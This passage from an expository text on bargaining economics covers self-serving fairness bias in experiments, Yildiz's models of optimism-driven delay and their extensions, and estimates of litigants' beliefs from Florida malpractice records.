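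Gächter and Riedl had another 22 pairs judge fairness before the quiz, when nobody knew who would win. Future winners and losers gave nearly identical answers, but 23% of the pairs failed to reach a deal, compared with 16% in the main experiment. The samples are too small to show that the true rates differ. Still, the results show no sign of the benefit that learning roles late seemed to bring in the 1995 motorcycle experiment. The early judgments also did not predict how people bargained. Gächter and Riedl suggest that people reconsidered what was fair once they knew their own position, so writing down a neutral opinion may do little to hold them to it.

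### Negotiators with a one-sided history

People who have dealt with each other before may also disagree about whether the past should count. In *The pernicious role of asymmetric history in negotiations*, Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) had pairs of people in Budapest answer trivia questions and pool their earnings. In some pairs, the person with more correct answers took all the money, while in others the two shared it equally. Each pair then earned a second pot and had two rounds to agree on how to divide it. If they failed, the pot shrank by 20% and a random draw divided it. Each person's fallback was therefore worth 40% of the original pot on average, and both knew the rule.

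About 28% of the talks failed when one partner had taken everything in the first stage, compared with 8% when they had shared the first pot equally. When winners bargained with someone else's losing partner, 9% failed, so having lost was not enough to make talks fail more often. Among pairs with a one-sided history who failed to agree in the first round, 41% of losers repeated the same demand in the second, compared with 14% of winners.

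Dezső and colleagues surveyed partners about fairness only after the talks. They hadn't asked beforehand what division each partner thought fair, so they could only infer that biased ideas of fairness caused the failures. Dezső and Loewenstein (2019), in *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, asked about fairness before the talks. They also chose the winners by tossing coins, so that skill played no part. Each person labelled pictures for 1,500 forints, a little under €5. A single toss decided which partner got paid in pairs with a shared history, while each partner had a separate toss in the other pairs. Everyone then took a quiz, learned how much each partner had added to the new pot, and guessed what division neutral spectators would consider fair, earning 300 forints for a good guess.

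Talks failed in 22% of the 91 pairs with a shared history, compared with 7% of the 75 pairs in which one person had won and the other had lost on separate tosses. The table shows how much of the pot each group thought the loser should get beyond what he or she had put in.

| | Losers' view | Winners' view | Spectators' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toss for both partners | 17% | 1% | 23% |
| Separate tosses | 7% | 1% | 2% |

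Coin tosses decided who won, so the differences between losers' and winners' answers are evidence of self-serving bias. The payment for accuracy makes it less likely that people were only pretending to hold their views. The spectators' answers suggest which side was biased. After a single toss, the losers wanted slightly less than the spectators thought they deserved, while the winners' answers were far from the spectators'. After separate tosses, the winners agreed with the spectators, and the losers asked for more than the spectators thought fair.

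Dezső and Loewenstein estimate that disagreement about fairness accounts for 28% of the effect of a shared history on whether talks reach an impasse. Most of the effect would then come from other causes, such as a wish to get even. They did not randomize people's beliefs about fairness, which weakens the estimate.

The two views in this dispute rest on the familiar principles that people should keep what they contribute and that those with bad luck deserve compensation. A winner who holds the first view may be sincere and might have held it as a loser too. The experiment shows only that winners as a group favour it more than they would have if they had lost the coin toss.

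Outside the laboratory, people aren't randomly assigned to sides. Dezső and Loewenstein mention climate talks, in which poorer countries want richer ones to pay more because of their past emissions, while richer countries prefer to disregard the past. Nobody can observe what a rich country's government would say if the country were poor, so its position could be a principle, a bias or a tactic. The positions of the presidents in Pennsylvania are ambiguous for the same reason.

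People with a self-serving idea of fairness expect neutral judges to share it. Dezső and Loewenstein see some hope in this, since both sides should then be willing to accept arbitration. But the same expectation can make them less willing to settle. If the fallback is a ruling by a neutral arbitrator, each side expects the ruling to match its own idea of fairness, so a disagreement about what is fair becomes a disagreement about what the arbitrator will decide. Had the spectators been arbitrators, winners who shared a history with the loser would have expected to give up about 1% of the pot in compensation, but would have lost 23%.

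## Dividing a dollar when each side expects a stronger position later

When the parties to a lawsuit or an arbitration cannot agree, an outsider decides for them. In many other negotiations nobody does, and parties who fail to agree today bargain again later. They can still be too optimistic, because each may expect to be in a stronger position by then. Yildiz found in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003) that this optimism can delay agreement, but that if both parties will remain optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately.

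### A shrinking dollar and an uncertain proposer

Suppose the client now insists that the two printers, Ines and Karl, bid jointly, so that neither earns anything without the other. They have one dollar to divide and a fixed number of dates on which to do it, starting with date 0. On each date, chance determines which of them proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, they move to the next date, and a deal made then is worth only δ times as much, where δ is between 0 and 1. If the last date passes without a deal, both get nothing.

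The proposer has an advantage, since the other party can refuse only by letting part of the dollar go to waste. In the standard model, due to Stahl and Rubinstein, everyone knows the order of the offers and the parties agree immediately. Yildiz changed one assumption. Ines puts her chance of being the proposer on date t at p₁(t), Karl puts his at p₂(t), and the two figures need not add up to 1. Both figures are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they can clash only if the parties have different priors. The level of optimism about date t is

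y(t) = p₁(t) + p₂(t) − 1.

The parties' optimism about a future round is the sum of the probabilities they each assign to being the proposer, minus 1. It is 0 if they have a common prior, 1 if each is certain of being the proposer, and −1 if each is certain that the other will be.

All bargaining power in this model comes from the chance to propose. That may be realistic in a legislature, where members who control the agenda shape the result, but most negotiations have no such procedure. Yildiz therefore treats the chance of proposing, in his later survey, as a stand-in for bargaining power in general, meaning the share a party would get of the savings from agreeing today. A union that expects a labour shortage next year would have a high p for that year.

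### When talks stall

Let V₁(t) and V₂(t) be what Ines and Karl each expect to get if the talks reach date t, before they learn who will propose. Both are in dollars of that date. Their sum is S(t), which Yildiz calls the perceived size of the pie. When the parties are optimistic, S(t) can be more than the one dollar they are dividing.

On date t, Ines can refuse any offer and wait, which is worth δV₁(t+1) to her, so she will accept nothing less. Karl will accept nothing less than δV₂(t+1). These are their reservation values, and the bargaining range is empty when

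δS(t+1) > 1.

If δS(t+1) exceeds 1, the parties do not agree on date t, whoever proposes. Otherwise the proposer offers the other party its reservation value and keeps the rest, which equals the proposer's own reservation value plus the width of the bargaining range, 1 − δS(t+1).

Suppose there are only two dates, δ is 0.6, and each party is always certain that it will make every remaining offer, so y is 1. On date 1, refusing means getting nothing, so the proposer takes the whole dollar, and each party expects to be the proposer. Since a dollar on date 1 is worth 0.60 on date 0, each wants at least 0.60 to settle on date 0. Together they want 1.20, so they cannot agree on that date. The court model has the same two-period structure, with a verdict in place of the last offer.

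Now give them four dates. The table starts from the last date and works backwards.

| Date | Least that each will accept | Total | Result | Proposer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Deal | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | No deal | – |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.72 | Deal | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.384 | 0.768 | Deal | 0.616 |

Dates 2 and 3 repeat the two-date example. On date 1, both parties know that a refusal means waiting until date 3, when a dollar will be worth only 0.36 in date 1 money, so the proposer offers 0.36 and keeps 0.64. On date 0, each party is certain it will be the proposer on date 1, but it would then get only 0.64, which is worth 0.384 on date 0, so they agree at once.

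Neither party is less confident than before. But on the last date the proposer gets the whole dollar, whereas on date 1 the proposer gets only 0.28 more than the other party.

When δ is 0.6, the parties fail to agree on date 0 only if there are exactly two dates. More patient parties can delay longer. If δ is 0.9 and there are seven dates, they let six pass and then divide a dollar that has lost 47% of its value, but if there are eight dates, they agree immediately.

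### The immediate agreement theorem

To show that this is not a quirk of the example, assume for now that the parties' beliefs about who will propose on each date do not depend on who proposed earlier. On a date when a deal is possible, Ines gets at least her reservation value, and she gets the width of the range as well if she proposes:

V₁(t) = δV₁(t+1) + p₁(t)[1 − δS(t+1)].

Adding Karl's equation, and using the fact that p₁ + p₂ = 1 + y, gives

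S(t) = 1 + y(t)[1 − δS(t+1)].

On a date when the talks stall, both parties merely wait, so S(t) = δS(t+1).

Yildiz proves that if y(t) is never negative up to some distant date, the parties would reach agreement at every earlier date except, possibly, a limited number just before the distant one. That number depends only on δ, so if the distant date is far enough away, they agree at date 0. The proof works backwards, like the table.

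A stall cannot last very long. Neither party can expect more than a dollar, so the sum of their expectations, S, is at most 2. Each step back through a stall multiplies S by the discount factor δ, and after enough steps δS is no longer above 1. When δ is 0.9, a stall lasts at most six dates.

Let t be the last date before the stall on which the parties can agree. Because the talks stall on date t+1, δS(t+2) is greater than 1, and this is also the value of S(t+1). Because the parties can agree on date t, S(t+1) is no more than 1/δ. So S(t+1) lies between 1 and 1/δ. (If there is no stall to begin with, S is still at least 1, because y is not negative.)

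Once S is between 1 and 1/δ, it stays there at all earlier dates. If S(t+1) is within these limits, the width of the range, 1 − δS(t+1), is between 0 and 1 − δ. With two parties, y(t) is between 0 and 1, so S(t) is between 1 and 2 − δ. This upper limit is never greater than 1/δ, because δ(2 − δ) = 1 − (1 − δ)², which is at most 1. The parties can therefore also agree at date t−1 and, by the same argument, at every earlier date. In talks with no final date, two parties who are never pessimistic always agree immediately.

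Suppose Karl expects to be the proposer next month. If Ines will still be optimistic then, she will refuse to settle for little, so being the proposer will gain him little. Karl anticipates this and sees no reason to wait, even if he is certain he will be the proposer. Ines makes the same allowance for Karl's optimism. If δ is 0.9, the proposer's advantage when the other party remains optimistic is at most ten cents, so even complete certainty of being the proposer cannot justify losing a tenth of the dollar by waiting.

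### What the theorem assumes

Optimism must last for the parties to agree at once. If both know that after some date neither will expect to propose, they behave as if the talks ended on that date, and they may delay agreement until then. Yildiz proves that parties with a long enough horizon still agree at once if their optimism, y, falls by no more than (1 − δ)/δ from one date to the next, or about 0.11 when δ is 0.9.

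The theorem also needs the assumption that beliefs about later dates do not depend on who has proposed so far. In Yildiz's counterexample, each party thinks that he or she is more likely than not to make the next offer, as long as nobody has proposed twice in a row. Both agree that the first to do so will be the favourite on every later date. If the parties are patient enough, they do not agree for as long as the offers alternate, because each expects to win the lasting advantage soon. The delay has no upper limit. (Optimists who learn from events may wait for a similar reason, as some Florida malpractice suits suggest.)

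The result about gradual decline can fail for the same reason. Suppose neither party expects to propose on date 0, each is certain that the other will propose on date 1, and both agree that whoever proposes on date 1 will never propose again. Each party's pessimism about making the date 1 offer then makes it optimistic about making all later offers. With δ at 0.9, each expects to be offered 0.90 on date 1, because the other will have no power afterwards. That offer is worth 0.81 today, so the two parties' expectations sum to 1.62, more than the dollar available.

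The parties must also know each other's beliefs. Suppose that δ is 0.6 and that Karl is certain he will make every offer. He thinks there is an 80% chance that Ines agrees with him, in which case she would accept a share of zero. But she is certain that she will propose on date 1 and that he will propose on every other date. She therefore expects to keep 0.40 on date 1 and wants at least 0.24 today. Karl could offer her 0.24 and keep 0.76 for sure, but demanding the whole dollar gives him an expected 0.80, so he demands it and Ines refuses. When beliefs are hidden, a party also has a reason to hold out in order to seem optimistic, because a party believed to be optimistic gets a better deal.

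Finally, the theorem assumes that one party's loss is always the other's equal gain. Yildiz also gives a counterexample showing that the theorem can fail without this assumption, but a weaker version still holds: the parties agree immediately if their optimism stays high enough for long enough.

Some disagreements never cause delay. Suppose the talks may collapse after any refusal, leaving both parties with nothing, and the parties disagree about how likely this is. Yildiz shows that they still agree immediately, no matter how few dates they have to bargain. Waiting cannot improve either party's position, because only a collapse would prove the party who feared it right, and a collapse would leave nothing to divide.

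### A fallback that a party can take alone

In all these examples, a party can profit from its optimism only if the other side eventually accepts a deal. The theorem does not cover a party that expects to walk away and take something on its own, a fallback economists call an outside option.

Suppose that the discount factor δ is 0.9 and that neither Ines nor Karl has a fallback on date 0. Ines is certain that from date 1 on she will have a fallback worth 0.60 and Karl will have none. Karl is certain of the opposite. Each therefore expects at least 0.60 on date 1, which is worth 0.54 on date 0. Together they want at least 1.08, which is more than the dollar, so they cannot agree on date 0. Adding more dates does not help, because neither needs the other's consent to collect the 0.60. If each expects a fallback worth B, they cannot agree on date 0 whenever 2δB is greater than 1.

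Without the fallbacks, the same two people would agree. In a very long negotiation where δ is 0.9 and each is certain of making every offer, waiting is worth only about 0.47 to each of them. The total is about 0.95, which is less than the dollar they are dividing. Each person's certainty of getting a 60-cent fallback is therefore a bigger obstacle to agreement than each person's certainty of making every offer.

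The failure can be very wasteful. If Ines turns out to be right and many dates remain, she takes her 0.60 on date 1 and Karl gets nothing. Both would have been better off if she had taken 0.70 on date 0 and left him 0.30.

Optimism about a fallback does not always have this effect. Yildiz also considers a case in which only Ines may have a fallback. She is certain it is worth B, Karl is certain it is worth nothing, and they learn its value for each date as that date begins. Short talks can stall, but long ones end on date 0, either with a deal or with Ines walking out. In the example where they each expect 0.60, the talks stall at any length because the two fallbacks, after discounting, add up to more than the dollar. The same condition makes the bargaining range empty in a simple lawsuit.

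### Waiting for a deadline

Negotiators often settle just before a deadline. Unions and employers reach agreements hours before a strike, and litigants settle right before trial. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2016) gives the example of the 2011 American debt ceiling negotiations, in which party leaders agreed to raise the limit on July 31, three days before the Treasury was due to default. The pattern also appears in laboratory experiments.

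Optimism can explain it, because on the last date the proposer can take everything. Suppose the last date is k periods away. Ines can wait for it, which is worth δᵏp₁ to her, and Karl can do the same. They cannot agree now if these two values add up to more than 1, which happens when

y > (1 − δᵏ)/δᵏ,

where y is their optimism about the last date. The right-hand side is the value lost by waiting, as a share of what will be left.

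With δ at 0.9 and three periods to go, the dollar will be worth 0.729 on the last date and the threshold is 0.37. If each party sees a 70% chance of making the final offer, y is 0.40. Waiting is worth 0.51 to each, so they wait and lose 27 cents. With the same optimism about every date but four periods to go, waiting is worth only 0.46 to each, and they agree immediately. A deadline therefore delays a deal only if it is close enough to be worth waiting for.

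This explanation is less robust than it looks. Simsek and Yildiz (2009) point out in *Durable Bargaining Power and Stochastic Deadlines* that the delay disappears if the timing of the deadline is at all uncertain, as it often is in practice, and the parties can make offers in quick succession. The proposer's advantage is whatever a refusal would waste. A refusal wastes the whole dollar if the deadline is certain to fall before the next offer, but almost nothing if it will probably fall later.

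Simsek and Yildiz avoid this problem by assuming that bargaining power changes only when something important happens, such as an election or a scandal. Both parties know who is stronger now, but each expects the next event to help its own side. If a deadline could arrive at any moment, today's balance of power will probably still hold when it does, so that balance largely determines the split.

To make this precise, let r be the rate at which delay destroys value, including the risk that the deadline falls, and let λ be the rate at which important events occur. Their ratio, ρ = r/λ, measures how little bargaining power is likely to change over the time that matters. While conditions are stable, current power has a weight of

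k(ρ) = ρ/(ρ + 1 + y)

in what each party expects to get, where y is now the parties' optimism about their power after the next event. Suppose that ρ rises from ρ₀ to ρ₁ on a known day, because the deadline may fall at any time from then on. The parties refuse to settle for some time before that day if y × k(ρ₁) is greater than ρ₀.

For example, suppose that important events occur once a year on average, that delay normally destroys value at a rate of 20% a year, and that each party expects to hold three-quarters of the power after the next event, so y is 0.5. Suppose also that a deadline will arrive, on average, about five weeks after a certain day. On that day ρ rises from 0.2 to 10.2 and k(ρ₁) is 0.87, so the condition holds easily (0.44 against 0.2). By Simsek and Yildiz's formula, the parties will not agree during the 17 months before that day, and will settle on the day itself.

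An election can have the same effect, since it determines who holds power for years. Simsek and Yildiz cite a finding that between 1947 and 1990 the US Congress passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. Legislators may also have stalled for other reasons, for instance because a deal could have changed how people voted.

Last-minute deals are generally weak evidence of optimism, because other theories predict them too. In *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, Wittbrodt (2025) shows that the same pattern can arise when a bargainer loses track of the date. Someone who doesn't know how little time is left may rationally reject an ultimatum, so the other side has to make fair offers near the deadline.

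### Three or more parties

With more than two parties, optimism can delay a deal even if the level of optimism never changes and the deadline is far away. *Waiting to settle* (Ali, 2006) extended Yildiz's model to any number of parties who must all consent. Optimism is again the sum of the chances each party thinks it has of proposing, minus 1, but with n parties it can be as high as n − 1.

In Ali's example, three people have five dates, δ is 0.57, and each is always certain of making every remaining offer.

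| Date | Least that each will accept | Total | Result | Proposer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Deal | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.71 | No deal | – |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.975 | Deal | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Deal | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.342 | 1.03 | No deal | – |

On date 2, the other two want so much that the proposer keeps barely more than they do. So on date 1 nobody thinks date 2 is worth waiting for, and the proposer can keep 60% of the dollar. That makes date 1 so attractive that on date 0 everyone wants to wait for it. They reach a deal on date 1, after 43% of the value has been lost.

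The difference lies in how S changes from one date to the one before. The equation S(t) = 1 + y[1 − δS(t+1)] has a fixed point at (1 + y)/(1 + δy). Each step back moves S to the other side of this point and multiplies its distance from it by δy. With two parties, y is never above 1, so δy is below 1 and the swings die out. If δy is above 1, the swings grow until the talks stall, and then the swings start again. Ali proves that, apart from coincidental values, there are then arbitrarily long negotiations that begin with a stall. In the three-person example with 51 dates, agreement is possible on odd-numbered dates but not on even-numbered ones until near the end. Ali likens the dates when agreement is possible to the "ripe moments" of real disputes.

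Such optimism is extreme. δy exceeds 1 only if the parties' estimates of their own chances of proposing add up to more than 2, although only one of them can propose. With three parties, these estimates would have to average more than two-thirds. If their optimism is more moderate, they agree at once in any sufficiently long negotiation, as two parties do.

The loss from delay depends on how much value disappears between offers. Ali calculates that three parties who each believe they have a 90% chance of proposing lose 10% of the dollar in long talks when δ is 0.9, and 30% when δ is 0.7. Ten parties who are all certain of proposing lose 51% when δ is 0.7. The loss shrinks towards zero as offers become more frequent, so lasting optimism cannot explain costly delay among people who can make offers whenever they like.

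Bargaining is less likely to stall under simple majority rule than when everyone must consent, because someone who holds out for too much may be left out of the deal. For bargaining to stall, δy has to exceed 2 under simple majority rule, compared with 1 when everyone must consent.

With several parties, optimism can even speed up a deal. Yildiz describes an example by Alberto Galasso in which a firm will build a factory in one of two neighbouring cities and wants a payment from the host. The factory is worth 1 to the host and, say, 0.8 to the neighbour, which pays nothing. If the firm and the first city fail to agree, the firm negotiates one last time with one of the two cities, and either side is equally likely to make the only offer. The firm thinks this last negotiation is equally likely to be with either city.

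Suppose δ is 0.9. If the first city thinks there is a 50% chance that the firm will come back to it, waiting is worth 0.585 to the city and 0.45 to the firm. These add up to more than a dollar, so they cannot agree. If the city thinks the chance is 70%, waiting is worth only 0.531 to it, the total falls below a dollar, and they can agree. Waiting is worth less to the city because it thinks it is less likely to benefit from a factory next door without paying for it.

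### Delay that everyone foresees

In the deadline example, both parties know on date 0 that they will not settle before date 3. Each still prefers to wait because it expects to be in the stronger position at the end.

Private information makes delay possible but not certain. When Karl demanded the whole dollar because he did not know what Ines believed, he thought it 80% likely that she would accept immediately. He learns something about her if she refuses, whereas neither side learns anything from a delay that both predicted.

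In principle, one could use this difference to find out why a negotiation dragged on. If openly known disagreement were the only cause, one could predict the settlement date from the calendar, the parties' beliefs and how much they lose by waiting. If private information were the cause, some pairs would settle at once and others late, even in situations that looked the same from outside. In practice both causes are probably at work, because a negotiator gains from appearing optimistic and may say she can wait even when she doesn't believe it.

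A delay that the parties foresee can also be wasteful by their own estimates, unlike a trial that both litigants think is worth its cost. The two people waiting for date 3 each believe they have a 70% chance of being the proposer then, yet each expects only 0.51. If they are equally confident about date 1, both would prefer a contract that gives the whole dollar to whoever is the proposer on that date, because each would value it at 0.63. They cannot sign this contract in the model, which allows them to propose only a division of the dollar. As with litigants who cannot bet on a verdict, the delay depends partly on which contracts are available to them.

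### How far the criticism of Babcock and colleagues reaches

Babcock and colleagues argue that self-serving bias, which people notice only in others, can explain impasse without private information. Yildiz replies that the natural way to model this bias is as lasting optimism that both sides know about, and that in his model two such parties agree immediately. He concludes that those who attribute impasse to optimism must be relying on unstated assumptions. In a 2004 article, he names one of them, the "artificial" assumption that there are only two periods.

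This criticism mostly does not apply when the fallback is a court. A plaintiff who expects a large award expects a judge to order the defendant to pay it, so she does not need him to agree to it later. Her expected award is like Ines's fallback of 0.60, and further bargaining makes it less attractive only by adding to the costs. Yildiz excludes such cases from the theorem, and in his survey he calls the simple court model appropriate when the parties are optimistic about a final decision in court.

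Vasserman and Yildiz (2018), in *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*, confirm this in a model with many dates before the trial, where decisive evidence may turn up at any time. Slightly optimistic parties settle early, and moderately optimistic ones may wait until just before the trial. If the parties are optimistic enough, they go to court unless the evidence arrives first, no matter how far off the trial is.

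The criticism does raise a question about the motorcycle experiment, where a typical pair had room for a deal in the early rounds. If the students had cared only about money and known each other's forecasts, such a pair should have settled in the first round. Hoping to do better in a later round would not have changed this, because there is never more than $10,000 to win in such a round, and each failed round costs the two sides that same amount.

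The forecasts alone therefore do not explain why some pairs with room for a deal still went to the judge. But the students wrote their forecasts privately, so Yildiz's assumption that beliefs are common knowledge did not hold, and ideas of fairness may also have prevented agreement. The theorem does not contradict the finding that fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles before reading the file, but it counts against the simplest account of how the bias caused this, that it left those pairs with no deal that both sides would accept.

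Yildiz's argument applies more strongly to a strike that can end only when both sides sign a contract. A union that expects the employer to weaken next month is optimistic about its share of a later agreement, but the employer is equally confident, which should reduce what the union can hope to gain by waiting.

It also applies to most lawsuits in one respect. Vasserman and Yildiz report that only about 5% of American cases go to trial, but that the rest often settle after long, expensive delays. Comparing forecasts with legal costs can explain why a case goes to trial, but not why two parties who could have settled in the first month did so in the twentieth, unless their beliefs or costs changed in between.

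## Florida malpractice suits and waiting for the other side to learn

Two litigants, Ines and Karl, could settle in the first month but may still hold out for two years if each expects the evidence to change the other's mind. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) proposed this as an explanation for long delays. If Ines believes she has the stronger position, she must also believe events will probably prove it. Karl will see the same events, so she expects him to accept her terms eventually. Karl expects the same of her, so both wait. Yildiz gives the example of someone who wants to buy a friend's used car and lets the friend look for other buyers first, hoping he will come back with more realistic expectations.

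### How optimists expect to persuade each other

Ines and Karl are again dividing a dollar that shrinks by a factor δ with each refusal, and chance again picks the proposer. This time neither knows how often chance favours Ines, and they learn by keeping count. Both start out as if they had already watched n earlier dates, but they imagine different results. Ines thinks she made m₁ of those n offers, while Karl thinks she made only m₂. After t real dates, with Ines proposing on m of them, party i puts the chance that she will propose on any later date at

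(mᵢ + m)/(t + n).

The number n measures how firm their beliefs are, since a few real dates make little difference if n is large. Their optimism is Ines's estimate of this chance minus Karl's, or

y(t) = Δ/(t + n),

where Δ is m₁ − m₂, the initial difference in their beliefs. The count m has dropped out, so both know from the start how fast their optimism will decline, whoever ends up making the offers.

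Suppose n is 10, m₁ is 8 and m₂ is 2, so Δ is 6. Each party starts out 80% sure of making any given offer. If Ines makes the first one, her estimate of her chance rises only from 80% to 82%, but Karl's estimate of it rises from 20% to 27%. By date 11 she expects to have made about nine of the eleven offers, which would bring Karl's estimate up to 51%. Karl likewise expects her estimate of his chance to rise from 20% to 51%.

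### Why they settle while they still disagree

Yildiz proved that the parties settle on a date both can calculate at the start. Waiting is worthwhile only while the other side is learning quickly, and learning slows because each new observation matters less than the one before. Yildiz's later survey corrects an algebraic mistake in the 2004 article. In the corrected version, the parties do not settle while their optimism is falling by more than 2(1 − δ)/δ per date, and they settle at the latest when the fall has slowed to (1 − δ)/δ.

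With δ at 0.99, these limits are about 0.020 and 0.010, so the two sides settle between about date 7 and date 14. Solving the model backwards with these numbers gives a settlement at date 11.

| Date | Optimism | Fall by the next date | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.055 | Both wait |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.020 | Both wait, though the limits would allow a deal |
| 11 | 0.29 | 0.013 | Deal |
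| 14 | 0.25 | 0.010 | Latest date that the limits allow |
| 584 | 0.01 | almost 0 | Optimism is too small to delay any deal |

At the start, each party values waiting at about 56 cents in today's money. That makes $1.13 in total, so no split of the dollar satisfies both. By date 11 the dollar has lost about a tenth of its value.

The parties are still quite optimistic when they settle, but neither expects the other's views to change much more. If they began just as optimistic but n were 60, they would settle at once, because each would need six times as much evidence to change the other's mind. More patient parties wait longer but lose less. With δ at 0.999, they settle between dates 45 and 66 and lose 4% to 6% of the value. Yildiz calculates that such delay can destroy up to about 17% of the value.

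A very stubborn optimist may even get a quick deal. Yildiz describes a model by Thanassoulis in which a seller and a buyer disagree about whether a second buyer exists. As time passes and nobody else appears, both grow more doubtful that one does. A moderately confident seller changes his mind fast enough to make waiting worthwhile for the buyer, but a nearly certain one learns so slowly that the buyer may give in.

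### Waiting for decisive evidence before a trial

Litigants wait for documents, witnesses and expert reports. Vasserman and Yildiz simplify this to a single decisive piece of evidence, such as a surveillance tape, which may turn up at any time and reveal how the judge would rule. Once it appears, the parties settle immediately, for nothing if it clears the defendant and for a sum S if it proves him liable. Let λ be the rate at which such evidence arrives, c the joint cost of keeping the case open for a year, and y the plaintiff's estimate of her chance minus the defendant's. Before the evidence arrives, their forecasts of the resulting settlement differ by yS. When the two sides have equal costs and equal bargaining power, they wait if

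λyS > c.

Suppose the $100,000 claim has joint trial costs of $20,000, keeping the case open costs $5,000 a year, and decisive evidence takes two years to arrive on average. S is then $100,000. If the two estimates are less than 10 points apart, the parties settle at once. If the gap is between 10 and 20 points, they wait for the evidence and settle just before the trial if none has arrived. If the gap is above 20 points, they go to trial unless the evidence arrives first. The 20-point threshold is the same as in the simple court model, while the 10-point threshold depends on how much waiting costs and how fast evidence arrives.

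Faster evidence therefore ends some disputes sooner, but the prospect of it also gives the parties a reason to hold out. Vasserman and Yildiz suggest that courts schedule discovery, in which the two sides obtain evidence from each other, early in a case so that the parties don't put off settling until it happens. They also find that the British rule lengthens delays, because making the loser pay both sides' legal costs increases the amount at stake.

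### Inferring beliefs from Florida's files

Florida requires malpractice insurers to report every claim they close to the state's insurance regulator. The reports give the dates, the payment and the defendant's legal costs, but not what either side expected to happen in court. Watanabe (2005, *Learning and Bargaining in Dispute Resolution*) tried to infer those expectations from cases between 1985 and 1999. A companion paper (Watanabe 2007, *Estimating the Degree of Expert's Agency Problem*) describes 5,379 claims from the same files, all against physicians and involving death or major permanent injury.

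| How the claim ended | Share of claims | Average duration | Average payment | Average defence costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff dropped it | 29% | 1.8 years | $0 | $24,000 |
| Settled without a lawsuit | 9% | 0.8 years | $314,000 | $9,000 |
| Settled after a lawsuit began | 54% | 2.5 years | $303,000 | $54,000 |
| Plaintiff won in court | 2% | 3.5 years | $542,000 | $128,000 |
| Plaintiff lost in court | 7% | 3.0 years | $0 | $83,000 |

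Watanabe's litigants bargain once a quarter. Evidence favouring one side may arrive in any quarter, and both sides see it. They revise their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning by the same counting rule as Ines and Karl, except that some quarters bring no evidence. Each quarter, each side weighs the cost of waiting against what it hopes to gain if new evidence persuades the other. If no evidence could ever arrive, they would either settle on the first day or go to trial, so late settlements are possible only because the litigants are waiting to learn.

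For any set of starting beliefs, this model predicts how many cases settle in each quarter, for how much, and how many reach a verdict. Watanabe looked for the beliefs whose predictions best matched the records. According to Yildiz, in the best match plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning at 0.96, while defendants put the plaintiff's chance at 0.30. Watanabe estimated the true chance at 0.50, so plaintiffs overestimated their chance of winning by 92% and defendants overestimated theirs by 40%. The average delay between filing and settlement was 6.6 quarters in the fitted model and 7.4 in the data.

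The model can fit the data well even if people did not hold these beliefs. In the 2007 paper, Watanabe added the dropped claims and allowed for the interests of plaintiffs' lawyers, who bear the legal costs in return for a share of the payment. The plaintiffs' estimate of their chance of winning stayed at 0.96, but the defendants' estimate of that chance fell from 0.30 to 0.03. These beliefs were also so weak that one unfavourable piece of evidence would lower a plaintiff's estimate from 96% to below 1%. Watanabe suggests that the model may produce this result because it allows only one piece of evidence per quarter. It is hard to believe that experienced lawyers and insurers held views this extreme and this easily changed.

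The inference also depends on the model's assumptions that both sides know each other's beliefs, that neither has private information, and that neither minds risk. The files do not include the plaintiffs' legal costs, so Watanabe assumes they follow the same distribution as the defendants'. The model leaves out other reasons for delay, so if a case dragged on because a patient was still recovering or a lawyer was busy, the delay would be attributed to optimism and slow learning.

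### A much smaller estimate from the same state records

Merlo and Tang (2019), in an article also called *Bargaining with Optimism*, inferred the two sides' beliefs from whether cases settled and for how much, rather than from when they settled. Florida law requires both sides to attend a settlement conference before a trial. In Merlo and Tang's model, the defendant makes a single offer there, equal to the least the plaintiff will accept. Leaving aside the value of getting money sooner, this is the compensation at stake multiplied by the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning. A plaintiff who accepts $60,000 when $100,000 is at stake must therefore think her chance is 60%. The share of talks that fail indicates the two sides' combined optimism, because talks fail only when that optimism outweighs the defendant's legal costs.

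Preliminary estimates for 8,765 cases appear in slides that Merlo and Tang presented in 2016.

| Injury | Plaintiff's estimate of winning | Defendant's estimate of winning | Excess over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity | 45.7% | 57.6% | 3.3 points |
| Medium severity | 55.8% | 46.6% | 2.4 points |
| High severity | 88.4% | 16.1% | 4.5 points |
| Death | 90.5% | 12.2% | 2.7 points |

The published version covers 6,405 cases from 1984 to 1999. It confirms that patients were more optimistic and doctors more pessimistic when injuries were worse, according to Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019). The published abstract adds that the two sides' joint optimism falls as injuries get worse.

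The last column of the table measures mutual optimism, which is 66 points in Watanabe's first pair of estimates. In the gravest cases, Watanabe's estimates of plaintiffs' beliefs are similar to Merlo and Tang's. The two studies differ on optimism because Merlo and Tang estimate that defendants expect to lose nearly all of those cases. If Merlo and Tang are right, the doctors do not have a self-serving bias, at least when the injury is severe.

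Merlo and Tang's figures depend heavily on the assumption that the defendant makes the only offer. Suppose $300,000 is at stake, both sides put the plaintiff's chance at 50%, and a trial would cost the defendant $45,000. The plaintiff would accept $150,000 and the defendant would pay up to $195,000. If they split the difference, she receives $172,500, and a researcher who assumes she got only her minimum will conclude that she thought her chance was 57.5%. The slides also require the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning to add up to more than 100% in every case. The averages therefore had to show optimism, and they are better evidence that it was small than that it existed.

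Optimism this small would not explain the long waits. Watanabe's 2007 estimates put the chance that evidence arrives in the fourth quarter after filing at about 10%, and each side's litigation costs at about $5,800 a quarter. If a proven claim is worth $542,000, the average award, then under Vasserman and Yildiz's rule the parties should wait another quarter only if their estimates are at least 22 points apart. The small optimism could be consistent with the long waits if the parties had already learned a good deal by the time of the settlement conference. But Merlo and Tang were explaining why conferences fail, and the same beliefs may not also explain why cases take years.

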